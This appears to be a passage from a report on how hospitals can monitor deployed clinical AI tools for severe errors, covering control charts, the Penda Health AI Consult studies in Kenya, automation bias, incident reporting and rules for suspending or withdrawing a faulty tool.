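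The paper covers only predictive models, such as risk scores, and leaves language models for future work. Its two-step design would be risky for an LLM tool. A vendor can replace the model while the patients and their records stay the same, so the first step might find no change in the data and the second would never run. The hospital should therefore track severe errors continuously, whether or not the data have changed.

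### Watching inputs for drift

Hospitals often monitor a tool's inputs because they can do so without waiting for expert reviews. Feng and colleagues describe charts for inputs such as patients' ages, laboratory values and images, and separate charts for the relationship between inputs and outcomes. In their simulation of a tool that predicts low blood pressure, that relationship changed at the 30th patient and the alarm sounded at the 35th. But the simulated change was large, and every patient provided a measurement. A severe error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs provides far less data for detecting a change.

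A change in inputs can be harmless. If a hospital opened a clinic for older patients, the average age in its records would rise and a drift chart might raise an alarm, even if the tool worked just as well for them. To avoid such alarms, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes checking for an excessive increase in the model's expected loss, a measure of how bad its mistakes are on average. To track severe errors, the loss would have to give them enough weight, or it would hide them as average accuracy does.

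Input drift charts can also show no change while severe errors increase. A model update or a new prompt can cause more severe errors without changing any input. Even when the cause is a new kind of patient, a few unusual cases in every 1,000 would barely move the averages. Drift charts are still useful for deciding when to review more outputs, and they may help explain an alarm, but a stable chart is not evidence that the severe-error rate is stable.

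Judging a tool by patient outcomes creates a different problem. Feng and colleagues give the example of an alert for low blood pressure that leads staff to treat a patient, who then never develops it. The alert looks wrong because the treatment prevented what it predicted. The more effective the tool, the faster its performance will seem to decline. Another paper led by Feng, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), simulated six ways to monitor such tools and found that some performed better than others. Reviewers can avoid much of this problem by judging the output using only what was known when the tool ran.

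### Pooling across tasks

A hospital can detect some problems sooner by combining results from several tools. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks that use the same language model for the same kind of work. For example, summarising a hospital stay, drafting a visit note and writing discharge instructions all require the model to summarise.

Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model for all three tasks. Reviewers occasionally find missing information in each task, but too rarely to show a pattern. When the hospital combines the results, it finds that omissions increase once the input exceeds a certain length, so it shortens the inputs for all three. The proposal includes no test of how well the method works.

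Pooling tasks does make a shared increase in errors easier to detect, though. Suppose each of three tasks normally has one severe omission a month, and one month each has three. For any one task, a count of at least three would occur by chance in 8% of months, but a combined total of at least nine would occur in only 0.4%. The hospital can therefore detect the increase sooner by pooling, but it still has to review 1,000 outputs from each task.

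Combining tasks makes sense only if they are likely to fail together. If an update caused more omissions in visit notes but fewer in discharge instructions, the combined total might not change. Kellogg and colleagues expect that very high-risk tasks will still need their own monitoring.

### Pooling across hospitals

One hospital may take years to gather enough reviews, so it may want to share results with others that use the same tool. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a way to monitor AI at several hospitals without moving patients' images in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Software at two NHS trusts processed 1,462 old chest X-rays with two commercial AI products and sent only summary results to a central dashboard. Luis works for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

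FAMOS used CUSUM charts to track how often the products reported each finding, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The researchers set each alarm level with 5,000 simulations so that a stable product would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm. At the one site with usable data, the charts raised four alarms, including one for a product that began reporting more masses in the middle of the chest. Neither vendor updated its model during the study. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some alarms may have been due to chance, since they ran many charts without adjusting for the number. Twenty charts with a 5% chance each would produce one false alarm on average.

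FAMOS also flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and 90% of these had real image problems, such as poor positioning. However, the method set its threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so it would have flagged somewhat under 10% of them whatever their quality. The study shows that hospitals can share monitoring results while keeping images on site. It doesn't show that FAMOS can detect severe errors, because nobody checked whether the products' answers were right and the trusts didn't pool error counts. The second trust's data on inputs and AI findings were unavailable because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days.

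Pooling error counts can hide a problem at one hospital. Suppose ten hospitals each normally find an average of one severe error a month, and a faulty template raises the average at one of them to three. The combined average then rises only from 10 to 12. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the total has a reference value of 14.4, so its sum would usually fall and it might never raise an alarm. The hospital's own CUSUM would detect the problem in about three months.

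A network should therefore keep both combined and local charts. Ten local charts at alarm level 4 would together produce about one false alarm a year. Raising the level to 5 would reduce that to about one every two years, but each hospital would take longer to detect a real increase.

A hospital that uses only its own past rate as a baseline may never notice that it has always done worse than others. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating Baseline Rates Used for Heart CUSUM* (2025) gives a UK failure rate of 6.2% for children's heart transplants, which combines rates of 1.7% at one centre and 13.3% at another. These rates do not account for how ill the children were, so they don't prove that one centre provided worse care. But if the second centre's chart used only that centre's own rate as the baseline, 13.3% would count as normal. NHS Blood and Transplant compares every centre with the national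 rate, and gives centres below the national rate a second chart based on their own rate.

### Resetting the baseline

Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said that any change in hardware or software should prompt a new check of the tool's performance. Such a change should not automatically prompt a new baseline, however. If an update doubles the average from one severe error a month to two, and the hospital calculates a new baseline from the following months, the CUSUM will treat two errors a month as normal. After several such updates, the rate could be many times the original without triggering an alarm.

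It is safer to keep the old baseline through the update and start an additional chart on the day of the change. The hospital should adopt a new baseline only after comparing the two rates and deciding that the new rate is acceptable. Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed minimum standard. For severe errors, this would be a maximum rate that stays the same however often the baseline changes. A stable rate can still be unacceptable, and Benneyan gives the extreme example of a hospital that consistently makes harmful errors with half of its medications.

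Baselines also become outdated when patients change. Groves, Brennan and Matheny (2013), in *Time-series and risk-adjusted control charts*, explain that control charts from industry need to account for differences between patients, such as their type of illness. A CUSUM can do this by replacing the fixed average with the number of severe errors expected from that month's cases:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 1.44 × E_t),

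where E_t is the expected number and 1.44 again applies to a doubling. The same formula handles months in which experts review more or fewer outputs than usual.

In an earlier example, a new referral clinic brought in more unusual cases and doubled the severe-error rate of an unchanged tool. The expected number of severe errors in 1,000 outputs would rise from about 10 to about 20. If reviewers found 20, the adjusted chart would correctly show no change in the tool. But patients would still be exposed to twice as many severe errors, so the hospital should also keep an unadjusted chart. An alarm on only the unadjusted chart suggests that the tool is the same but that the hospital is now using it for patients it handles badly.

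## Following severe errors to clinicians' decisions and patients

A chart of severe errors tracks what a tool produces, but not how many of those errors clinicians act on or whether patients are injured. Researchers have followed all of these steps in three studies of AI Consult, the decision-support tool in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics. Penda changed the tool between the first and second studies.

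| | Audit | Quality-improvement study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of AI Consult | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Language model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Dates of visits | July to September 2024 | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | 1,469 visits | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Main question | Was the advice safe, and did clinicians use it? | Did clinicians make fewer errors? | Did patients do better? |

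### Harmful advice that matched the guidelines

In version 1, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice and got several paragraphs of text, without the red, yellow and green ratings that Penda added later. Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review the advice from 1,469 visits. The physicians judged that it matched local guidelines in 1,455 visits (99%) but found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%).

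Both figures can be right because the reviewers judged harm and agreement with guidelines separately. Only 14 responses failed to match the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones matched them and would have passed at a hospital that monitored only agreement with guidelines. A response counted as matching even if it only mostly did, so it could recommend the right tests and treatment but add a drug that the patient shouldn't take. Unsuitable drugs were the most common problem, in 54 responses, followed by failure to mention an important possible diagnosis, in 37.

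Korom and colleagues describe an earlier audit of version 1, in which Penda's own quality team scored 99 responses and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of version 1's responses had been harmful by the team's standards, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently. They may have disagreed less about severe errors. The later reviewers rated only 2.5% of responses as major safety concerns, and at that rate a sample of 99 would contain none about 8% of the time.

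### How much of the harmful advice clinicians used

Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final record, 25 fully and 42 partly. In 118 visits, AI Consult reduced risks already present in the clinicians' notes. The paper's summary describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118, but the detailed results list 67 as fully mitigated and 51 as partly mitigated. In another 362 visits, the tool gave helpful advice about a risky plan but the clinician kept to the plan, so clinicians used about a quarter of the helpful advice, compared with more than half of the harmful advice.

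This comparison may make clinicians look worse than they were. Most of the major safety concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. If the clinician left that treatment in place, the harmful advice appeared in the final record even though nobody had changed anything. Clinicians usually had to edit the plan to use helpful advice, and in 62% of visits they made no changes in response to the tool. A hospital that measures adoption should count errors that clinicians added on the tool's advice separately from errors that the tool failed to correct.

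Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice and found no adverse outcomes. This is only mildly reassuring, because by the rule of three, finding none among 67 patients is consistent with a risk of up to about 4%, and the team could have missed patients who went to another clinic.

### Fewer errors in the quality-improvement study

At each of 15 clinics, Penda gave version 2, which ran automatically, to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random. For the others, the tool ran silently and logged the advice it would have given. Physicians then rated a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had seen the advice. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians given the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

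The physicians' definition of an error covered much more than severe errors. The published figures imply that they found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool. They also found them in 34% of visits where AI Consult's final treatment rating was green. A green rating on a dangerous plan would be a severe omission by the tool, and a hospital that reviewed only red alerts would miss it.

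### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether version 2 improved patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, non-physicians who provide most primary care in Kenya, to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). The 9,691 patients were grouped by their clinician's assignment. They report that the tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April, so it is unclear which release clinicians used in the first weeks.

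Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A case counted as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and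 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 in the tool group and 585 in the comparison group. The trial makes it unlikely that the tool caused a large increase in treatment failures, but it doesn't show that the tool prevented them.

Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, according to physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits. Better plans may not have changed outcomes much because most patients recover from minor illnesses whatever the clinician does. The researchers had also designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was a large effect to expect.

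A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as clearly unsafe or inappropriate. These ratings suggest that about 1% of red alerts contained clearly bad advice. Because the review covered only red alerts, it couldn't find dangerous plans that the tool had rated green.

Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered their decision justified in only 284 cases. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned alerts the panel had rated safe, so the more common problem was probably that clinicians didn't fully follow good advice.

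### What the trial can rule out

During the trial, 27 patients went to hospital and 6 died. Reviewers did not attribute any of these 33 serious adverse events to AI Consult. With zero attributed events among about 4,700 patients in the tool group, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of serious harm from the tool at roughly 1 in 1,600. At that rate, the tool could seriously harm as many as 250 patients a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

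Even this limit is somewhat optimistic, because outcomes may cluster by clinician. To allow for this, the researchers assumed they needed 1.5 times as many patients. If the same factor applied to serious harm, the limit would be about 1 in 1,000.

The limit also depends on the reviewers having attributed every event correctly. Comparing all deaths and hospital admissions in the trial's two groups provides a check that doesn't need attribution. There were 14 among the analysed patients in the tool group and 17 in the other. But the confidence interval for the adjusted odds ran from 70% lower to 94% higher, and the upper end would mean about one extra death or admission for every 300 patients. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients,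 and the team decided not to extend the trial.

The trial also does not show that the harmful advice found in the 2024 audit left patients unharmed, because it tested a different version of the AI, with a new prompt and a new way of presenting advice.

### Why outcomes are a poor alarm

Serious harm is rare, and most of it is unrelated to the tool. Suppose a tool makes severe errors in 1% of visits, clinicians adopt half of them, and one in ten adopted errors puts a patient in hospital. The tool then causes 0.5 admissions per 1,000 visits. If another 3.5 admissions per 1,000 visits would have happened anyway, the total is 4.

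If an update doubled the tool's severe errors, admissions would rise only from 4 to 4.5 per 1,000. By the same normal approximation as in earlier sections, a hospital would have to follow about 103,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Expert reviewers could detect the doubling by reading about 1,000 outputs.

Outcomes also take time to appear. The Kenyan trial followed patients for only two weeks, which is too short to see the effects of many missed cancers or untreated chronic diseases. In the quality-improvement study, follow-up calls after eight days reached fewer than 40% of patients.

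Some outcome measures can make bad care look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicines they wanted. If a hospital used visits to other clinics as a sign of harm, a tool that led clinicians to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics might appear to improve care.

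Outcomes are still worth collecting because they can reveal harm that output reviewers didn't anticipate. A cluster of injuries should prompt an investigation even if the severe-error rate looks normal.

### Attributing an injury to an output

To decide whether an output injured a patient, reviewers have to judge what would have happened without it. They can compare the clinician's notes before and after the advice, as the auditors did in Kenya. But a clinician who adds a drug after reading the advice may have been about to add it anyway, and Agweyu and colleagues point out that they couldn't know what the clinician was thinking but hadn't written down.

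One of the two deaths that staff reported during the quality-improvement study was of an infant who came to a Penda clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult issued several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. The advice might have prevented the death, but Penda couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen it, because the system did not yet record when clinicians acknowledged an alert and did not display red alerts reliably. A review of outputs alone would have missed this problem because the advice was good.

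The other patient who died was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician didn't have access to the tool. AI Consult was running silently and produced red alerts that nobody could see. As with any silent trial, nobody can tell whether the clinician would have followed them.

Whether a hospital attributes an error to the tool also depends on how it treats omissions. Korom and colleagues conclude that AI Consult's advice did not actively cause harm in any reported case. But in three of the seven reports from clinicians with the tool, it had failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of those three, the patient received a drug that doctors should avoid in the first three months of pregnancy. A hospital that counts such failures as errors could classify that case as a severe error by the tool.

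Reviewers could therefore record four things instead of a simple yes or no: whether the output contained an error or omission, whether the clinician saw it, whether the plan changed afterwards, and how likely it is that a better output would have prevented the injury. They will often disagree about the last, but they can answer the others mostly from the logs.

### Whether clinicians catch severe errors

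Many hospitals rely on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes before they reach patients. The Kenyan audit suggests that this protection can be weak. Clinicians did not act on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations (42%), and some of these clinicians may have ignored the tool rather than recognised a mistake.

Experiments also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when it is wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's answer gave them no significant protection. In a 2026 trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in the use of AI. These experiments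 don't measure how often clinicians would be misled in practice, where bad advice is much rarer. But that rarity could worsen automation bias, because people have little reason to check a tool that is usually right.

Encouraging clinicians to act on a tool's alerts could also lead them to follow bad advice. Penda tracked how often visits ended with an unresolved red alert, told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, and coached them. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% in the tool group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. This was probably beneficial overall, since most red alerts were sound. But a clinician who wants a good score has a reason to follow the unsound ones too. A hospital that scores clinicians this way should also measure how often they reject bad advice.

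Clinicians can also influence the model. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. This may help explain why AI Consult endorsed wrong treatments that were already in the chart. The tool has to read the clinician's plan to check it, so its response is not an independent second opinion.

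### Counting errors that clinicians and models share

A clinician is more likely to catch a model's mistake if the two tend to err on different patients. In October 2026, Amoei and colleagues proposed that hospitals measure this before adopting a tool. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The model then works from the same information, and experts score both against a reference standard. The table shows the researchers' hypothetical example of 1,000 cases.

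| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians made 95 errors and the model made 75. If the errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 7 cases, but both were wrong in 15. The researchers suggest rejecting a tool if this overlap exceeds a preset limit, such as 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and setting a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

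In the example, the clinicians had the right answer in 60 of the model's 75 errors, so their own judgement could have protected patients from at most 80% of them. Automation bias would lower that figure. Suppose the clinicians accepted a quarter of the model's good corrections and 58% of its bad advice, roughly as in the Kenyan audit. They would fix 20 of their own errors but adopt about 35 new ones, so their total errors would rise from 95 to 110. The balance was better in Kenya because the tool had about four chances to correct a risky plan for every harmful recommendation it made.

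For this reason, Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers. They also recommend repeating it after deployment, since an update could make the model more accurate overall while shifting its errors to patients whom clinicians also misjudge. Clinicians would have to keep recording their own judgement before seeing the model's answer, which takes time. If the model receives that judgement as input, its answer may no longer be independent.

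The count could be more informative if it separated cases in which the clinician and the AI gave the same wrong answer from those in which they gave different ones. Nobody would have a reason to question a wrong answer they agreed on, whereas a disagreement gives the clinician a reason to look again. Amoei and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a second clinician.

The proposal is untested, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count for its own cases. Even 1,000 cases are far too few to establish that errors are independent, as an earlier section showed, and severe errors are rarer. If clinicians and the model each made severe errors in 1% of cases, and did so independently, both would make one in the same case only once in 10,000 cases. A small audit might still show a hospital which kinds of patient both tend to get wrong, and so where it can't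 rely on clinicians to catch the model's errors.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports start from a problem someone noticed, so they can uncover failures that nobody thought to look for. But most errors never lead to a report. During the quality-improvement study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports in nearly 40,000 visits, while the physicians who rated the notes found treatment errors in about half their sample. Many of those errors were minor, but the gap is still too large for report counts to indicate how often errors occur.

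Staff may not know an AI output was wrong. ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that works on patient safety, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI outputs were wrong.

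Staff who notice an error may not report it. ECRI's list of the top patient safety concerns for 2026, published by Advisory Board (2026), includes failure to recognise and report harm. 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases* adds that a culture of blame can discourage staff from reporting.

In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports about medical devices since 1972, to cover AI errors explicitly. Clinicians and hospitals can confidentially report a wrong output, a malfunction or a near miss, even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the person who sent it, and may warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. ECRI also plans to work with the FDA on tracking AI devices in hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the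 FDA* (2026). The network could reveal that several hospitals have had the same rare failure, a pattern that none of them would recognise from its own cases. It can't measure a severe-error rate, because ECRI won't know how many outputs each tool produced or how many errors went unreported.

### FDA reports and the TruDi system

The FDA's device reports have the same weaknesses. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, and 16% of the reports described actual harm. People are probably more likely to report an error that injured someone, so the 16% is not a reliable estimate of how often the devices' errors harm patients.

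One example is TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters' February 2026 investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the company selling it added AI in 2021, and at least 100 in the following four years. The later reports described injuries to at least 10 people, and most of these injuries allegedly involved TruDi showing surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

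Reports about TruDi rose from about 3 a year to about 25. The reports don't include the number of operations, so the increase alone doesn't show that adding AI made the system more dangerous. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event.

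The reports don't establish whether the AI caused the injuries either. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that there is no credible evidence of a connection. An FDA recall record describes a fault in one version of TruDi's software that displayed the tip of a surgical instrument in the wrong place. The manufacturer didn't mention AI in its stated reason for the recall, so a fault in the non-AI parts of the software might produce the same kind of error.

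Reuters found at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to how the data were displayed. Medtronic has an interest in that conclusion, and an outsider would need the original recordings to check it.

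Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that an AI incident report include much of what a hospital should log anyway and, where possible, how many times people had used the tool. Penda could investigate its 12 reports in some detail because it had logged what AI Consult advised, or would have advised, during each visit.

With such logs, a hospital can also use one report to find similar errors. After the report about the drug in early pregnancy, for example, staff could search for every pregnant patient who was prescribed a drug that is unsafe at that stage, then check what the tool advised. If they found 200 such visits and the tool had given no warning in 30, they would know that it misses about 15% of these prescriptions, a rate they couldn't have calculated from the original report alone.

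## Who must monitor, and what to do when an alarm sounds

When an alarm sounds, the tool may have developed a fault, a reviewer may have become stricter, or errors may have risen by chance that month. The hospital has to find out which while clinicians are still using the tool. In the 18 studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals had tied it to specific corrective steps, so it helps to agree on those steps before the first alarm.

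### From the alarm to the repair

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' charts at admission. The tool writes 20,000 summaries a month, and experts review a random sample of 1,000. They usually find about five severe errors, but in March they find 14, which sets off the alarm.

Staff should first check whether the measurement has changed. Someone may have reworded the definition, added a reviewer or drawn the sample differently. If an automated checker helped to find the errors, staff should rerun it on its fixed set of outputs. In this example, none of these has changed. The March sample included summaries that had been rated before, and the reviewers gave them the same ratings again.

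Next, two other experts review the 14 cases again. They should also review the severe errors from earlier months again, without knowing which month each came from. Otherwise the hospital would compare a March count that excludes cases wrongly marked as severe errors with earlier counts that include them. The experts confirm 12 of the 14 errors from March and 13 of the 15 from December to February, so the monthly count has risen from about four to 12.

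The hospital then looks for something the confirmed cases have in common. It finds in its log that the vendor updated the tool on 1 March. Most of the March errors involve missing medicines, and the cases show a pattern when sorted by chart length.

| Severe errors in the reviewed summaries | Charts over 50,000 words | Shorter charts |
|---|---|---|
| December to February | 3 of 300 (1%) | 10 of 2,700 (0.4%) |
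| March | 9 of 100 (9%) | 3 of 900 (0.3%) |

Chart length seems the likely cause, but patients with long charts also tend to be sicker and take more medicines, so the updated tool might be failing on complicated cases instead. Staff can test this by deleting duplicated notes from the nine long charts until each is under 50,000 words, then running each chart through the tool several times. They can also add irrelevant old notes to some short charts. If the missing medicines reappear when the long charts are shortened, and others disappear when the short charts are padded, length is probably the cause. The vendor might then find that the update reduced how much of the chart the software passes to the model.

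If the errors could kill someone, the hospital should add safeguards as soon as the alarm sounds, without waiting for this investigation to end, and remove them if the alarm turns out to be false. Before anyone knows the cause, pharmacists could check the medicines in every summary, or the hospital could switch the tool off on the wards where a missing drug would be most dangerous. Once the pattern is clear, the hospital can stop using the tool for long charts and keep it for the other 90% of charts. Warning clinicians is easier, but it is weak protection on its own, since clinicians in the Kenyan audit used more than half of the harmful advice they received.

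The hospital also has to find the patients the fault has already affected. The tool summarised about 2,000 long charts in March, so a 9% error rate means about 180 severe errors (confidence interval about 80 to 330), of which the reviewers saw nine. Software can compare the medication list in each of the 2,000 charts with its summary and give clinicians a much shorter list of patients to check.

Longer-term options are to restrict the tool, repair it, roll it back or withdraw it. Restricting the tool is quick and usually doesn't need the vendor's help, but staff would have to summarise 2,000 charts a month themselves. Rolling back to the February version would restore a known error rate, but also any faults the update had fixed. It may also be impossible if the model's supplier has retired the old version. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* therefore recommends that institutions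 keep the ability to suspend or roll back a system, and validate and approve each update as a formal change.

A repair can introduce new errors. If the vendor splits long charts into parts and summarises each one separately, the tool might list a drug that a doctor has stopped, because the start is recorded in one part and the stop in another. Withdrawing the tool makes sense if nobody can find the cause, or if the other options leave the rate of severe errors too high.

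Before the hospital uses the repaired tool on long charts again, it should test the tool on new long charts, because the vendor may have adjusted the repair until it worked on the original nine. The tool could run silently while experts review 200 new summaries, and the hospital could accept the repair if no more than five contain severe errors. A tool back at its old error rate of 1% would pass about 98% of the time, and one still at 9% would almost never pass. But a tool at 3% would pass about 44% of the time, so the hospital should review additional long charts for a few more months. It should also keep up its ordinary random sample in case the repair has made the summaries of shorter charts worse.

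### Setting the level for withdrawal in advance

The alarm level is set to detect a rise in the severe-error rate, so it is separate from the withdrawal level, which marks when the rate is too high. A very safe tool could become slightly less safe, set off an alarm and still be worth using.

The hospital should choose the withdrawal level before it deploys the tool. By the time an alarm sounds, some staff will depend on the tool and others will have argued for buying it, so they could easily persuade themselves that a level just above the latest count is acceptable.

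Researchers offer little guidance on where to set the threshold for action. Dolin and colleagues write that the acceptable decline in performance depends on the application and should reflect what is clinically meaningful. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists criteria that a hospital could set beforehand, including clinically important missed cases and harmful actions that follow from an output. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, calls for future studies to clarify which measures should trigger action.

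A hospital can set an absolute ceiling, such as no more than three severe errors that clinicians adopt from the tool per 1,000 visits. It can check the ceiling every month using only the tool's outputs and the charts, and can write it into the vendor's contract. A ceiling also keeps a hospital from accepting a poor tool just because its existing care is poor. If a hospital's clinicians made twice as many severe errors as those elsewhere, a tool could improve care there and still be much more dangerous than necessary.

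There is also a moral argument for a ceiling. The patients a tool injures are often not the ones it would have helped. Some would have been safe with a clinician working alone, and they may not think it fair that they were injured while the tool protected someone else.

The alternative is to judge the tool against the comparator, the severe-error rate of the care that patients would receive without it. The decision-support tool in an earlier example added 4 severe errors per 1,000 visits but lowered the total from 30 to 22 per 1,000. A ceiling of 3 added errors would force the hospital to withdraw it. At 10,000 visits a month, withdrawing it would lead to about 80 more severe errors monthly. The harm could be greater if clinicians had lost some of their skill while relying on the tool.

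This is a strong argument for the comparator, but measuring it takes a lot of expert time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 22 and 30 severe errors per 1,000 visits, at the usual 5% significance level, experts would have to review about 6,200 visits with the tool and 6,200 without it. At ten minutes each, that is more than 2,000 hours of work. The best time to do this is during a gradual introduction, when some clinicians don't have the tool yet. An easier method is to score the decisions that clinicians recorded before the tool arrived, as the VALID researchers did with ward diagnoses, but patients and practice may have changed since then.

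Hospitals usually can't get a comparator from the research either. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared had registered trials, including 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices.

A hospital should compare the tool with the best option available, which might be an older version, a competitor's product or care without the tool. After a bad update, for example, the tool might still be safer than unaided care but worse than its previous version, so the hospital should roll back if it can.

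A hospital could use both approaches. If the tool exceeded the ceiling, the hospital would quickly suspend or restrict it, then use the comparator to help decide whether to withdraw it permanently. Automatically making the withdrawal permanent whenever the tool exceeded the ceiling would sometimes cause more harm than it prevented. If the hospital used only the comparator, a serious fault might continue for months while the hospital collected data.

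The rule should also specify what to do when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually will be. Suppose the ceiling is 1% of outputs and experts review 1,000. If they find 18 or more severe errors, the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the ceiling, and if they find three or fewer, it lies entirely below. With any count from 4 to 17, the interval includes the ceiling, so the true rate could be on either side. A hospital could reasonably suspend a tool that acts without a clinician whenever the estimate exceeds 1%. If a tool has been shown to prevent many severe errors, the hospital might instead restrict its use while waiting for stronger evidence.

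### Who has the information and who can act

No organisation could easily have handled the fault in the long charts on its own. The vendor knew what the update had changed and could have seen whether other hospitals had the same problem. The hospital had the full charts, the clinicians' responses and the patients' outcomes. A regulator would have had none of this information at first, but it has legal powers that a hospital lacks, such as the power to require a manufacturer to report or correct a problem.

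*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to take responsibility for monitoring, because faults are hard to find in a system whose workings hospitals can't see. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each side has a financial interest in its position. The hospitals are right that they can't inspect a closed model, but a vendor that never sees the patient's chart can't tell that a summary left out apixaban.

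*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes that vendors may supply documentation and updates, but the hospital remains responsible for approving and overseeing the tool, names a clinical owner for it and keeps its own record of the version in use. The hospital needs that record because the vendor may not know about every change to a model it rents. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, warn that a vendor may also have no contractual right to the model's documentation, and recommend securing access to it when buying the model. A hospital can similarly require its vendor to give notice of updates and keep the previous version available for a set period.

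Liability for an injury is separate from the duty to monitor, but it affects who has a reason to monitor. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a liability framework in 2026. It gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Doctors have little say in much of how developers build a tool and how organisations deploy it, so in the AMA's view nobody should expect them to keep AI from harming patients.

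In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. According to Bettelheim, it also wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data, and wants organisations that require staff to use a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors that result. This position is unsurprising, since the AMA represents the people whom patients would otherwise sue, but the evidence on automation bias supports part of its argument. A clinician's signature does not reliably show that the clinician could have caught the error.

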